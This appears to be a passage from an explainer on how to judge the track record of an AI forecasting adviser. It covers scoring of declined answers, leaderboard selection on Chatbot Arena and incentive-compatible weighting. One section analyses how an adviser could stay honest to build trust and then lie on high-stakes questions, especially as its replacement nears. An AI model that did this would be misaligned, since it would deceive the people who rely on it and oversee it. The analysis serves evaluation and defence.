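| Ships answered | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 121 | 4 | 121 | 117 | 109 | 85 |
| 200 | 180 | 20 | 180 | 160 | 120 | 0 |
| 250 | 205 | 45 | 205 | 160 | 70 | −200 |

Without a penalty, the adviser should answer for all 250 ships. With a penalty of 1, it scores the same whether it answers for 200 or 250, because the last 50 answers were no better than coin tosses. With a penalty of 3, the best of the three options is to decline 50 ships, and with a penalty of 9, it is to decline 125.

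The penalty for a wrong answer should reflect what a mistake costs. In the earlier example of the gas tankers, the adviser saved the port €500 per ship and a serious error cost €500,000. The penalty should therefore be 1,000 times the reward for a correct answer, which means the adviser should answer only if it is more than 99.9% sure. The port would also have to know that the adviser is right 99.9% of the time when it reports that level of confidence, and 200 answers are too few to show this.

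Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example of how much the share of questions each model answers can affect a comparison. They asked two OpenAI models 4,326 factual questions without telling the models how wrong answers would be scored.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
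| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |

o4-mini was more accurate across all questions, but GPT-5-mini was twice as accurate on the questions it chose to answer. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. The two were therefore about equally able to answer the questions, and GPT-5-mini's main advantage was in declining those it was likely to get wrong.

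Based on its first set of answers, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on all the questions could have been anywhere from 16% to 79%. It was near the bottom of that range, because the model guessed correctly on only about one in eleven of the questions it had declined. Assuming that an adviser would get half of its declined questions right may be reasonable for yes/no questions, but it can be far too generous when there are many possible answers.

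The researchers also tried a simple remedy on four larger models. Each model answered twice and declined if its answers were inconsistent. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised its score with a 1-point penalty from 0.43 to 0.52 per question. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. Without the remedy, stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. All four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so declining every question would have scored higher.

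Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold in practice, and that their three categories don't cover hedged answers such as "probably late". An adviser that states probabilities can avoid some of this difficulty. If it is unsure whether a ship will be late, it can give a 50% chance of delay, and the port can score that answer like any other.

### How forecasting platforms treat missed questions

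Forecasting platforms let people skip questions, so they need a rule for the gaps. Suppose a contest has five easy questions, on which forecasters average a Brier score of 0.05, and five hard ones, on which they average 0.21. An adviser exactly as good as the average forecaster answers only the easy ones. (Lower scores are better.)

| Treatment of missed questions | Adviser's score | Average forecaster's score |
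|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Fill in the average score on that question | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Fill in the score for saying 50% | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Ignoring the missed questions makes an ordinary adviser look excellent. Giving it forecasters' average score on those questions removes that advantage, but an adviser that answered nothing would then tie with the average forecaster. Recording a 50% forecast for each missed question treats not answering as complete uncertainty, which penalises people who skipped a question only because they were busy.

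Some platforms score each forecast relative to other people's forecasts on the same question. Metaculus has used a "peer score" of this kind, in which matching the others earns about zero and an unanswered question counts as zero. Forecasters then gain by answering wherever they expect to beat the others. If the ranking uses total points, a slightly better forecaster gains from every extra question, which favours AI systems because they don't tire. If it uses the average, forecasters gain by answering only where their advantage is largest.

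### Specialists

A port that combines several advisers needs a rule for updating their weights when some of them decline. In 1997 Freund, Schapire and colleagues, in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, adapted multiplicative weights to this case, building on a proposal by Avrim Blum. They call an adviser that may decline a *specialist*, which is "awake" when it answers and "asleep" when it doesn't. (Later papers often call the method "sleeping experts".)

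The port blends the forecasts of the awake advisers in proportion to their weights. When the outcome is known, it leaves the sleeping advisers' weights alone and updates each of the others by

new weight = old weight × (adviser's probability for what happened) / (blend's probability for what happened)

Suppose three advisers each have a weight of 1/3. One forecasts delays for every ship, one only for ships due in a storm, and one only for container ships. A bulk carrier is due in a storm. The general adviser gives a 60% chance of delay and the storm specialist 90%, so the blend is 75%. The ship is late. The general adviser's weight falls to 1/3 × 0.60/0.75 = 0.27, the storm specialist's rises to 0.40, and the container specialist's stays at 0.33 because it made no forecast.

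The guarantee for multiplicative weights was relative to the best single adviser, which makes little sense if no adviser answers every question. Freund and colleagues instead compare the blend with the best fixed mixture of specialists. It follows that if K advisers start with equal weights, then on the questions any one adviser answered, the blend's total log loss exceeds that adviser's by at most ln K, which is about 1.1 for three advisers.

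Bayes' rule gives the same limit when every adviser always answers. The limit still holds when advisers can skip questions, because an adviser's weight doesn't change on the questions it skips and can grow at most K-fold in total, from 1/K to 1.

The method also makes it hard for an adviser to gain weight by answering easy questions. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) explains that an awake adviser gains weight only if it does better than the blend. A specialist that answers only about ships already tied up at the quay gains almost no weight, because the other advisers get those right too.

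If only one adviser answers, however, the blend is that adviser's forecast, so the ratio is 1 and the adviser's weight can't fall, no matter how badly it does. The port can prevent this by adding a simple rule that always gives a forecast, such as the usual share of late ships. A specialist that has gained weight in summer also keeps that weight if it starts answering about winter ships, where it may be much worse.

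Specialists also suit sorting news articles by topic, because each one can be set to predict only when a particular word or combination of words appears. Freund and colleagues report that Cohen and Singer had already used one of the 1997 paper's algorithms for a task of this kind. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) applies the method to temperature forecasts. The 1997 paper also gives a version that follows changes in the best adviser, as Fixed Share does, without needing the number of changes in advance.

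### Questions nobody asks, and questions that never resolve

Planners also distort the record by choosing what to ask. If they ask only about ships that puzzle them, the adviser's accuracy on those ships probably understates its accuracy on all arrivals. If they stop asking about storms after a few bad predictions, the adviser's recent accuracy might rise even though the adviser has not improved. If the port kept a list of all arrivals by type, it could reweight the record to match the actual mix, but not for types the planners had never asked about.

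Some questions never resolve because of what people do with the advice. A bank that rejects everyone its adviser expects to default will never find out how many would have repaid. At the port, a ship that diverts to another harbour never berths, so nobody learns whether it would have been late. If ten more ships had diverted after the adviser made a prediction about them, the adviser's accuracy on all 260 could be anywhere from 69% to 92%.

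Questions that resolve at different speeds can temporarily distort a record. Suppose the port asks in January whether each of 100 cranes will break down within the year, and 20 do, at a steady rate. By the end of June, about ten questions have resolved, all of them "yes", because a "no" takes until December. An adviser that gave every crane a 20% chance, which is correct on average, has a Brier score of 0.64 at that point. One that said 60% looks much better, with a score of 0.16. By the end of the year, the first adviser's score is 0.16 and the second's is 0.32. The port can avoid this mistake by scoring each batch of questions only on the date by which all of them must resolve.

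### When developers choose which results to publish

A developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. In the earlier example, the top scorer among 20 equally good advisers got about 179 of 200 questions right, although each was right only 85% of the time in the long run. A buyer who sees all 20 scores can correct for luck, but a buyer who sees only the best of a developer's 20 scores doesn't know a correction is needed.

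*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found extensive private testing on Chatbot Arena, an influential website that ranks AI models. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta tested 27 private versions there in the month before it released Llama 4, and the site did not require developers to make all tested versions public.

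To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the gain from choosing the best of many versions, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

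Arena, which runs the site, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It also pointed out that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test several versions, and that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error.

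That last point is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of chance difference. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. With 27 identical copies and that margin, the highest score would be about 21 points too high on average. Arena is right that new votes would then gradually remove the advantage. It promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 versions at once.

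New votes don't remove the advantage when the versions really differ, because the developer may have found the one visitors like best. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good test should help developers find their best model. Finding that version is less helpful to a buyer who wants accurate shipping forecasts, or whose supplier sells a different version. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the ranked version was the one customers could get.

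Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking, and Arena was defending its product. The software developer Simon Willison thought Arena's first public response had missed the main issue. If developers can hide the scores of dozens of versions, the public also learns less about how well those developers build useful models.

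### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to log every refusal, including requests that timed out and answers such as "it depends". A port that files these as technical faults will overstate coverage. The log should also record the type of ship, because 50 refusals spread over all arrivals are a minor problem, but if all 50 were about ships due in storms, the record would contain little evidence about storms. The port can use the log to calculate the 72% and 92%, but not to find where the true figure lies between them.

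Fixing the questions in advance keeps the planners' choices from distorting the record. The port could decide in January to ask about every ship due on a Tuesday, whether or not anyone is curious about it. This takes little extra work when the adviser is a computer program. Developers can train their models on a published list of fixed questions, though. A rule that selects future ships avoids this problem because nobody knows the outcomes yet.

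Requiring an answer to every question closes the gap completely, and if the adviser also states its confidence, the port can plot the whole risk-coverage curve. But planners lose the benefit of refusals if they act on the forced guesses. To avoid this, the port can let the adviser decline as usual, ask it separately for a best guess, and hide that guess from the planners until the ship has berthed. The adviser may still respond to the second request differently than it would have if it had never had the option to decline.

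If asking again about every declined ship is impractical, a random audit is nearly as good. Suppose the port picks 20 of the 50 declined ships at random, asks for a best guess on each, and finds that 10 are right. The Wilson interval for accuracy on the declined ships is then about 30% to 70%. This puts accuracy on all 250 ships between about 78% and 86%, compared with 72% to 92% before the audit, ignoring chance variation in the other 200. The choice must be random because planners who picked the most interesting refusals would reintroduce selection bias.

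For published results, Singh and colleagues recommend banning developers from withdrawing scores and setting a public limit on how many private versions they can test at once, for example three. Publishing every score would let buyers correct for the number of attempts, provided that developers could not select versions elsewhere first. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a similar check on public figures. AI systems would sample each person's past claims, score them, and track who deletes old ones. It also suggests measuring how interesting the claims are, so that nobody can earn a perfect record by stating only the obvious. Forethought offers no evidence yet that these ideas work.

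A developer can choose which of 20 test results to advertise. The port's simpler defence is to rely on its own questions, which depend on the ships that arrive and not on the developer's choices. An adviser could still answer every question and pass every audit, yet give false answers to the few questions that matter most.

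## Can an adviser earn trust in order to exploit it?

Suppose the port authority pays each adviser's vendor in proportion to the adviser's weight in the blended forecast. The vendor can then profit by tuning the adviser to state whichever probabilities give it the most weight, even if they differ from its best estimates. An adviser can also look better by declining hard questions, but one that answers every question can still distort its probabilities.

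People already earn trust in order to exploit it. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, mention weather forecasters who announce a 25% chance of rain when they believe it is 5%, because the public dislikes being surprised by rain. Their main example is FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined US election polls, giving more weight to pollsters with better records, and published its ratings of the pollsters. A pollster could lose business because of a low rating, so pollsters had a reason to care how the site calculated the ratings.

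### Weights that reward honest reports

A weighting method is *incentive-compatible* if an adviser that cares only about its weight gets its highest expected weight by reporting what it believes, whatever the other advisers report. A proper scoring rule has this property for a single score, but the property may not hold once the port turns scores into weights.

In Roughgarden and Schrijvers's model, an adviser gets the highest expected weight by reporting honestly when the loss is the squared gap between forecast and outcome. After each question, the port multiplies the adviser's weight by 1 − η × loss, where η is the learning rate. Expected weight therefore falls linearly as expected loss rises, and the honest report gives the lowest expected loss.

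The plain gap causes the same problem here as it did for single scores. An adviser that believes a delay has a 49% chance gets its best expected score by reporting 0%. In the paper's example, a second adviser is certain of the delay and reports 100%. Their true beliefs average 74.5%, so a delay is clearly more likely than not, but the port sees only the reports of 0% and 100% and has no way to choose between them.

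FiveThirtyEight mainly used the plain gap to rate pollsters when Roughgarden and Schrijvers wrote, so they looked for repairs that would suit someone who has to keep it. The repairs update the weights with a proper scoring rule and use the plain gap only to judge the final forecast. They still cost a good deal in the worst case:

| Method of prediction | Honest advisers | Advisers that want weight, after the repair |
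|---|---|---|
| Always follow the side with more weight | 2 times the best adviser's loss | 3.41 times |
| Choose a side at random, in proportion to weight | 1 times | 2.62 times |

These are upper limits for long records. Without the repair, the first method's loss can be at least 4 times the best adviser's. Roughgarden and Schrijvers also proved that if advisers want weight and the port judges itself by the plain gap, then under mild conditions no method of this kind can bring regret per question down to zero. The port can avoid these problems by using the squared gap throughout.

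That conclusion assumes that an adviser cares about the absolute size of its weight. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, objected that reputation is usually relative. If the port doubled every adviser's weight, no adviser would gain influence. They assumed instead that advisers want a larger share of the total weight. Under that assumption, honest reporting is not always an adviser's best strategy under the standard update, even with the squared gap.

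Suppose ten advisers start with equal weights and η is 0.5. Nine report no chance that a ship will be late, while the tenth believes the chance is 50%. If the tenth reports 50%, its expected share of the total weight after the ship arrives is 12.57%. If it reports 62%, its expected share is 12.66%. When the ship is late, the other nine each lose half their weight, so whatever weight the tenth keeps is a larger part of the total. The tenth therefore gains by reporting a higher chance, which lets it keep more weight if the ship is late and less if it is on time. Its expected share rises by less than 0.1 percentage points when its report is 12 points above its belief.

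Freeman and colleagues borrowed their solution from *wagering mechanisms*, in which people bet on their own forecasts. Each adviser stakes a fraction η of its share, and the port redistributes the stakes according to accuracy:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own loss − average loss))

The average weights each adviser by its current share. Advisers that do better than average gain exactly what the others lose, so the shares still add up to one without the port having to divide by a changing total, the step that distorted the incentives. An adviser's expected share now falls linearly as its own expected loss rises, so honest reporting is again its best strategy.

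The repair loosens the bound on regret to 2√(T ln K) for T questions and K advisers. With two advisers and 300 questions, the bound is about 29, compared with about 10 for the ordinary multiplicative-weights method. In both cases, regret per question still shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows.

The guarantee is weaker if the port saves money by asking only one adviser about each ship. The port then doesn't learn how the others would have done, and the bound for Freeman and colleagues' method grows with T^(2/3) instead of the square root of T. For two advisers and 300 ships, the bound is about 250, which is almost no guarantee. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, proved that this growth rate is a limitation of the method, not of the original proof. Another truthful method might do better, but nobody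 had found one. Mortazavi and colleagues also cite a 2021 result by Frongillo and others that the ordinary exponential update is approximately truthful, which is good enough under some assumptions.

### The football experiment

Freeman and colleagues measured how much their repair worsened performance on forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight contest, in which members of the public gave probabilities for National Football League games. More than 15,000 people took part in each of two 267-game seasons, but only 302 in the first and 375 in the second forecast every game. The researchers drew groups of various sizes from these people, ten groups of each size, and ran every weighting method 50 times on each group.

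The truthful method had almost the same regret as the standard update it modifies. Both did worse than the exponential version, which has a better guarantee for squared loss. When the methods had access to only one forecaster per game, the truthful version did slightly worse than the usual one, but much better than its bound.

Every method in the experiment received the same recorded forecasts, so the comparison shows that the truthful method loses little accuracy when people would have given those forecasts anyway. It can't show how much people would have distorted their forecasts to gain weight under the standard update, or how much accuracy the truthful method would have saved.

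The truthful update also removes the incentive to misreport only for advisers that look one question ahead. An adviser that plans for its influence over many later questions may still gain by misreporting, although in the paper's examples the gain is negligible. Freeman and colleagues describe a second method that removes this incentive too. The port holds a lottery for each ship, giving more accurate advisers a better chance of winning, and follows the adviser that has won most often. This method did worse than the truthful update on the football data, especially with many forecasters, and nobody has proved that its regret per question shrinks to zero. Freeman and colleagues would use the truthful update in practice, even for advisers that plan ahead.

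All these methods assume that an adviser cares only about its weight. A vendor with a stake in how the port acts on a forecast might willingly give up weight to get the decision it wants.

### Friends and enemies

In 1985 the economist Joel Sobel analysed this problem in *A Theory of Credibility*. In his model, an adviser knows something that a decision maker needs to know. The decision maker hears from the adviser, acts, and then finds out whether the message was true. This happens repeatedly, and some decisions matter more than others. The adviser is either a friend, who wants the same outcome as the decision maker, or an enemy, who wants the opposite, and the decision maker doesn't know which.

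In Sobel's model, an adviser who is secretly an enemy and lies from the start would soon be ignored. So an enemy may give accurate and useful advice for some time to build trust, then lie when a decision is important enough. The lie exposes the enemy, who never gets the same trust again. Honest answers raise the decision maker's confidence in the adviser, but only to the extent that an enemy might have lied on those occasions.

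A much simpler model than Sobel's shows what this means for a track record. Suppose the vendor of the port's adviser also owns a shipping line. The port's trust brings the vendor €10,000 a month in fees. Call that 1 unit, and let each month count for a fraction d of the month before it. If the vendor keeps the port's trust, the future is worth

d + d² + d³ + … = d / (1 − d)

This is 19 units when d is 0.95 and 4 units when d is 0.8. Suppose the port always discovers a deliberately false forecast and then cancels the contract. A vendor that cares only about money will lie only if the extra profit from one lie exceeds €190,000 in the first case or €40,000 in the second. If the port would discover the lie only half the time, these thresholds fall by half.

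A false forecast about an ordinary cargo ship might gain the vendor's shipping line a few thousand euros by freeing a berth. This gain is far below either threshold, so even an entirely self-interested vendor would be honest about all 200 ships in the record. If the port was 90% sure beforehand that the vendor was friendly, it should still be 90% sure afterwards, because a friendly vendor and a self-interested one would have given the same answers.

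The port can learn more about the vendor's honesty from one honest answer above the threshold than from the 200 answers before it. Suppose a lie about one ship would earn the vendor €300,000, and a self-interested vendor would tell that lie half the time. If the forecast turns out to be honest, the port's confidence that the vendor is honest should rise from 90% to about 95%.

(The 200 answers remain good evidence of competence. An adviser can't be right about 90% of ships merely by meaning well.)

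This undermines the earlier target of about 3,000 answers without a serious error. That calculation assumed that errors occur at random, and at the same rate for future ships as for those in the record. A vendor that lies only when the stakes are high would give 3,000 correct answers about ordinary ships. Collecting more of these answers would narrow the confidence interval but make the port no safer from that vendor.

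### When the adviser expects replacement

The discount d reflects the risk of being replaced as well as impatience. If there is a 20% chance each month that the port will drop the adviser, even a perfectly patient vendor should use a d of 0.8, because it may never receive the later fees. Frequent replacement therefore lowers the stakes at which a self-interested adviser would stop being honest.

They fall further as a fixed end date approaches. Suppose a vendor with a d of 0.95 sells the port an adviser and has nothing else to sell. The port will use the adviser for exactly 14 months, about the lifetime of recent Claude models. In the first month, the remaining trust is worth 9.2 units. With two months left, roughly the notice that Anthropic promises before a retirement, it is worth 1.9 units, and in the last month it is worth nothing.

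Developers, however, have something else to sell. A developer's reputation outlasts any one version, and a lie discovered at one port could lose the developer customers everywhere. If the developer earned the same fees from 100 ports and stood to lose them all, the threshold at a d of 0.95 would be €19 million instead of €190,000. The developer would also have good reason to test each version for dishonesty before selling it.

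I find this reply... [removed]

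## How do people respond to an AI adviser's record?

The port authority can calculate how much weight its adviser deserves, but its planners may not give it that weight. For decades, psychologists have studied how much weight people give to advice, at first from humans and later from algorithms. Their usual benchmark is one half, which is right if two people's estimates are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. The students in Yaniv's study gave advice an average weight of only 0.27. According to *Seeking advice*, such underweighting is the most consistent finding in research on how people use advice.

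When Liu and Sinchaisri showed participants recommendations from two AI systems, the participants still gave their own first guess roughly a third of the weight. That weight would be right if the guess was as accurate as each recommendation and all the errors were unrelated, but too high if the AI systems were more accurate.

### How advisers gain and lose a reputation

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. People formed an opinion of an adviser quickly and revised it asymmetrically. Yaniv and Kleinberger concluded that an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

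Some asymmetry between mistakes and right answers is justified, though it sounds like a bias. Suppose the planners think a new adviser is either good, meaning right 90% of the time, or no better than a coin flip. Each right answer multiplies the odds that it is good by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each mistake multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so one mistake cancels nearly three right answers.

A mistake should change the planners' minds more if it comes early. If they start with even odds that the adviser is good, two right answers raise the chance to 76%, and a mistake then lowers it to 39%. After ten right answers the chance is 99.7%, and a mistake lowers it only to 98.6%. Planners who lose faith after an early mistake may therefore be reasoning well, but after 180 right answers they would need some other reason to lose it, such as news that the developer has replaced the model.

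### Avoiding algorithms after seeing them err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) compared people's reactions to mistakes by a statistical model and by a human in five studies with a total of 2,367 participants. In the first study, participants played a business-school admissions officer and predicted real students' class rank as a percentile. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus on ten more students, which paid $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

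Before choosing, participants saw the model's results for 15 students, their own results, both, or neither. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's on this task, and 90–97% larger on another, ranking US states by airline passengers. But in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. This included people who had seen both sets of results, even though 83% of them had seen the model outperform the human. In the first study, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by choosing the model, compared with $1.38 by relying on themselves.

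Seeing the model's record made people's beliefs about it more accurate but their choices worse. In the first study, people who had seen no results guessed that the model came within 5 percentiles 47% of the time. Judging by the bonuses, the true figure was about 18%. People who had seen only the model's results guessed 28%. Those who had seen both sets of results guessed 37% for the model and 32% for themselves, so on average they still thought the model was better.

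Beliefs about accuracy explain only part of people's aversion to the model. In the larger of the two airline studies, Dietvorst and colleagues looked at people who expected the model to predict perfectly more often than they would. Among them, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

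Port planners could easily be disappointed in the same way. If a vendor leads them to expect almost no mistakes, an adviser that is right 90% of the time will look like a failure, even if the planners are right only 80% of the time without it. Showing them both records might help, but the people in these experiments who saw both still often chose the less accurate option.

### Preferring algorithms before seeing them err

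Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem to have found the opposite. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then revised the estimate. Everyone doing the same task received the same advice, which was the average of many earlier participants' answers. Some participants read that it came from other people and some that it came from an algorithm. (Both were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm.)

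| Task | Participants | Weight on advice from "an algorithm" | Weight on advice from "other people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast songs' places in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict whom a stranger would find attractive | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

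The two sets of results are compatible because Logg and colleagues did not show participants how the algorithm had performed. Before seeing the model's results, Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also either preferred the model or had no clear preference. People's choices also depend on the alternative to the algorithm. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing any past results, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant, and 66% chose it over their own estimate. Some of what looks like distrust of algorithms may therefore be people's confidence in themselves.

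People preferred the algorithm's advice but still gave it far less weight than its accuracy justified. In a further experiment with 671 participants, the advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that averaged 314 people's estimates. The best weights were about 0.5 for the single person and close to 1 for the average, because averaging removes almost all the noise in individual guesses. Participants correctly gave the algorithm more weight (0.34) than the person (0.24), but they fell further short of the best weight for the algorithm.

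The preference for algorithms may not be general either. In 2022, Vodrahalli and others gave people the same advice on four tasks, labelled as coming from a human or an AI. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid plotted those data in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) and found that people changed their beliefs in similar ways under both labels.

### Does it help to tell people how accurate the adviser is?

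In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found that a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed both affected their trust in it. They measured trust by asking people about it and by counting how often people changed their predictions to match the model's. The effect of the stated accuracy could change with what people observed. If a port tells its planners that an adviser is right 90% of the time, for example, that figure may affect their trust differently once they have seen how the adviser performs.

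Kovach and colleagues ran a much more detailed test of disclosure. (The "DGP" in their title stands for data-generating process, which here means how the advice is produced.) They showed each of 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces. For each face, participants stated the probability that the person was over 21 when the picture was taken. An "AI Assistant" then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. The researchers paid participants based on a randomly chosen answer, using a proper scoring rule. After removing rounds that ran out of time, they had 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the advice.

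The AI judged 76.3% of the faces correctly. If any probability above 50% counts as an answer of "over 21", participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% afterwards. Adopting the AI's answer every time would have improved their accuracy by 14.5 percentage points instead of 4.4. Participants left their stated probability unchanged in 78.6% of cases, and 32 people never changed it.

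It was often reasonable for participants to leave a belief unchanged, because the AI often agreed with it. When they were already at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 and the AI agreed, their confidence changed by less than one percentage point on average. The table shows what happened when the AI disagreed. The last column applies Bayes' rule, using the AI's accuracy of 82.5% on people over 21 and 70% on people under 21. This calculation assumes that participants' initial beliefs were calibrated and that the AI's errors were independent of theirs.

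| First belief that the person is over 21 | AI's answer | Average change (percentage points) | Change under Bayes' rule (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | Over 21 | +29 | +4 |
| 40–50% | Over 21 | +8 | +24 |
| 50–60% | Under 21 | −8 | −32 |
| 90% or more | Under 21 | −20 | −7 |

People who were unsure adjusted their answers much too little in response to the AI, while those who were almost certain seem to have adjusted too much. But the Bayesian benchmark is misleading for people who were almost certain, because many had no good reason to be. The median participant's first answers had a Brier score of about 0.267, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% for every face. Kovach and colleagues calculated that following Bayes' rule would have helped people most when the AI contradicted a confident belief. Someone who ignored their own impression and gave the AI's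 answer a 76% chance each time would have scored about 0.18.

Kovach and colleagues told about half of the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time and did better than most humans. This group also saw a message in every round repeating the AI's accuracy on people over and under 21. After the advice, these participants were no more accurate than the other group, and they revised their beliefs in almost the same way.

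One reason may be that the figure hardly changed what people believed. At the end, participants who had read that the AI was right 76% of the time estimated its accuracy at 68% on average, while those who had received no figure estimated 67%. Even a larger change might not have mattered much, because participants who thought the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate gave it only about 0.03 more weight, on a measure that averaged 0.34.

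People also can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which answers to doubt. Kovach and colleagues suggest giving them information about how reliable the advice is in the case at hand, though the face experiment did not test this. At the port, that would mean telling planners that the adviser has been right about 96% of container ships and 72% of bulk carriers, instead of 90% overall.

### What did radiologists do?

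In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that showing professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, although giving them more information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves, even though both came partly from the same evidence.

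Making people trust the AI more would correct only one of these mistakes. Suppose a planner reads a delay notice and thinks a ship will be late, and the adviser agrees after reading the same notice. The planner should become only slightly more confident, because the two opinions share a source. If the adviser disagrees because it has also seen the weather forecast, the planner may need to change their mind. A planner who simply gives the adviser more weight will do better when the adviser has seen the forecast, but will become overconfident when it has only read the same notice.

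Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless people can overcome these errors, it is usually best to give each case either to a human alone or to the AI alone, and rarely to a human with AI assistance.

### Relying on the adviser too much

People can give advice too little weight on average and still follow it when they should not. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers in the radiology experiment, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI suggestions and sometimes dismiss valid ones. Researchers call the first *automation bias* and the second *automation neglect*.

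An average weight can hide both. Suppose the planners, without help, are right about 84% of the time on both kinds of ship. If they follow the adviser on the 150 container ships and rely on themselves for the 50 bulk carriers, they get 144 + 42 = 186 right. If they follow it on 150 ships chosen at random, they get about 177 right. They follow the adviser equally often in both cases, but in the first they follow it only on the ships where it is more accurate than they are.

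Participants in the face experiment could not reliably tell when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They revised their answers in almost the same way in both cases. They became more accurate because the AI was right more often than they were.

A related problem is *automation complacency*, in which people stop checking a system carefully because it is usually right. A planner who checks five answers a day from an adviser that is right 90% of the time will find a mistake about every two days. If the adviser improves to 99%, the planner will find one about every 20 days, and checking will start to feel like a waste of time. This would be especially dangerous for gas tankers, where the port wanted a person to check every answer because a serious error would be so rare. The experiment with faces took only 40 minutes, so it cannot show what happens to a planner's attention over a year.

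Language models can give fluent explanations with their answers, which may persuade people whether or not the answers are right. Participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues and by Logg and colleagues received numbers, and those in the face experiment saw one of two fixed phrases, so these results can't show how much a confident paragraph would sway a planner. Logg and colleagues found that changing only the label on a piece of advice could shift the weight people gave it by 0.12 to 0.16, so accuracy isn't the only thing that affects how much people rely on advice. Kovach and colleagues think language models may be more persuasive than their AI Assistant, partly because the models can explain themselves, but leave the question to future experiments.

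In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, from the Radiological Society of North America, the cardiologist Eric Topol says that several recent studies of generative AI have not found the expected benefit from combining it with physicians. He adds that it is too early to be definitive. A disappointing result from the combination also doesn't show whether the physicians relied on the AI too much or too little.

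### When the adviser's reliability changes

The port also needs to know how quickly its planners will adjust when the adviser gets better or worse. Bansal and colleagues' game is the closest of these experiments to the port's situation. In that game, people did worse for a while after an update introduced new errors.

Adjusting as fast as possible would be a mistake. With the CUSUM rule described earlier, the port needed about 60 resolved questions on average, or roughly two weeks at five ships a day, to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%. A planner who still trusts the adviser during those two weeks isn't necessarily being stubborn. A planner who gives up after two mistakes in a row will react faster, but an unchanged adviser that is right 90% of the time makes two in a row about once every 110 ships, so the planner would abandon a good adviser about every three weeks.

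Trust may also recover more slowly than the adviser's accuracy. Suppose a fault makes the adviser less accurate for a week, and the developer then repairs it. Planners who have stopped looking at its answers will not see the improvement. The asymmetry that Yaniv and Kleinberger described would slow the recovery of trust further, because each new right answer improves the adviser's reputation less than each mistake damaged it.

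The face experiment gives some reason to doubt that a warning would be enough, since people who received accurate information about the AI hardly changed how they used it. But that information was close to what people already believed, and the AI stayed the same throughout. Planners warned that the developer had replaced the model the night before would learn something they could not have guessed. The warning might also work better if it included an instruction, such as to check all container ships for the next fortnight, because planners would not have to work out for themselves how much weight to now give the AI's advice.

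Feedback probably matters too. Kovach and colleagues never told participants which answers were right, but looked at what they did after the AI seemed to make a mistake, for example by contradicting a belief they felt sure of and refused to change. People seemed to change their beliefs slightly less on the next face, but the effect almost disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the true outcome after every forecast, and their participants lost confidence in the model. At the port, where outcomes arrive days or weeks after the advice, planners may keep their trust for a while and then lose it quickly when several bad results come in together.

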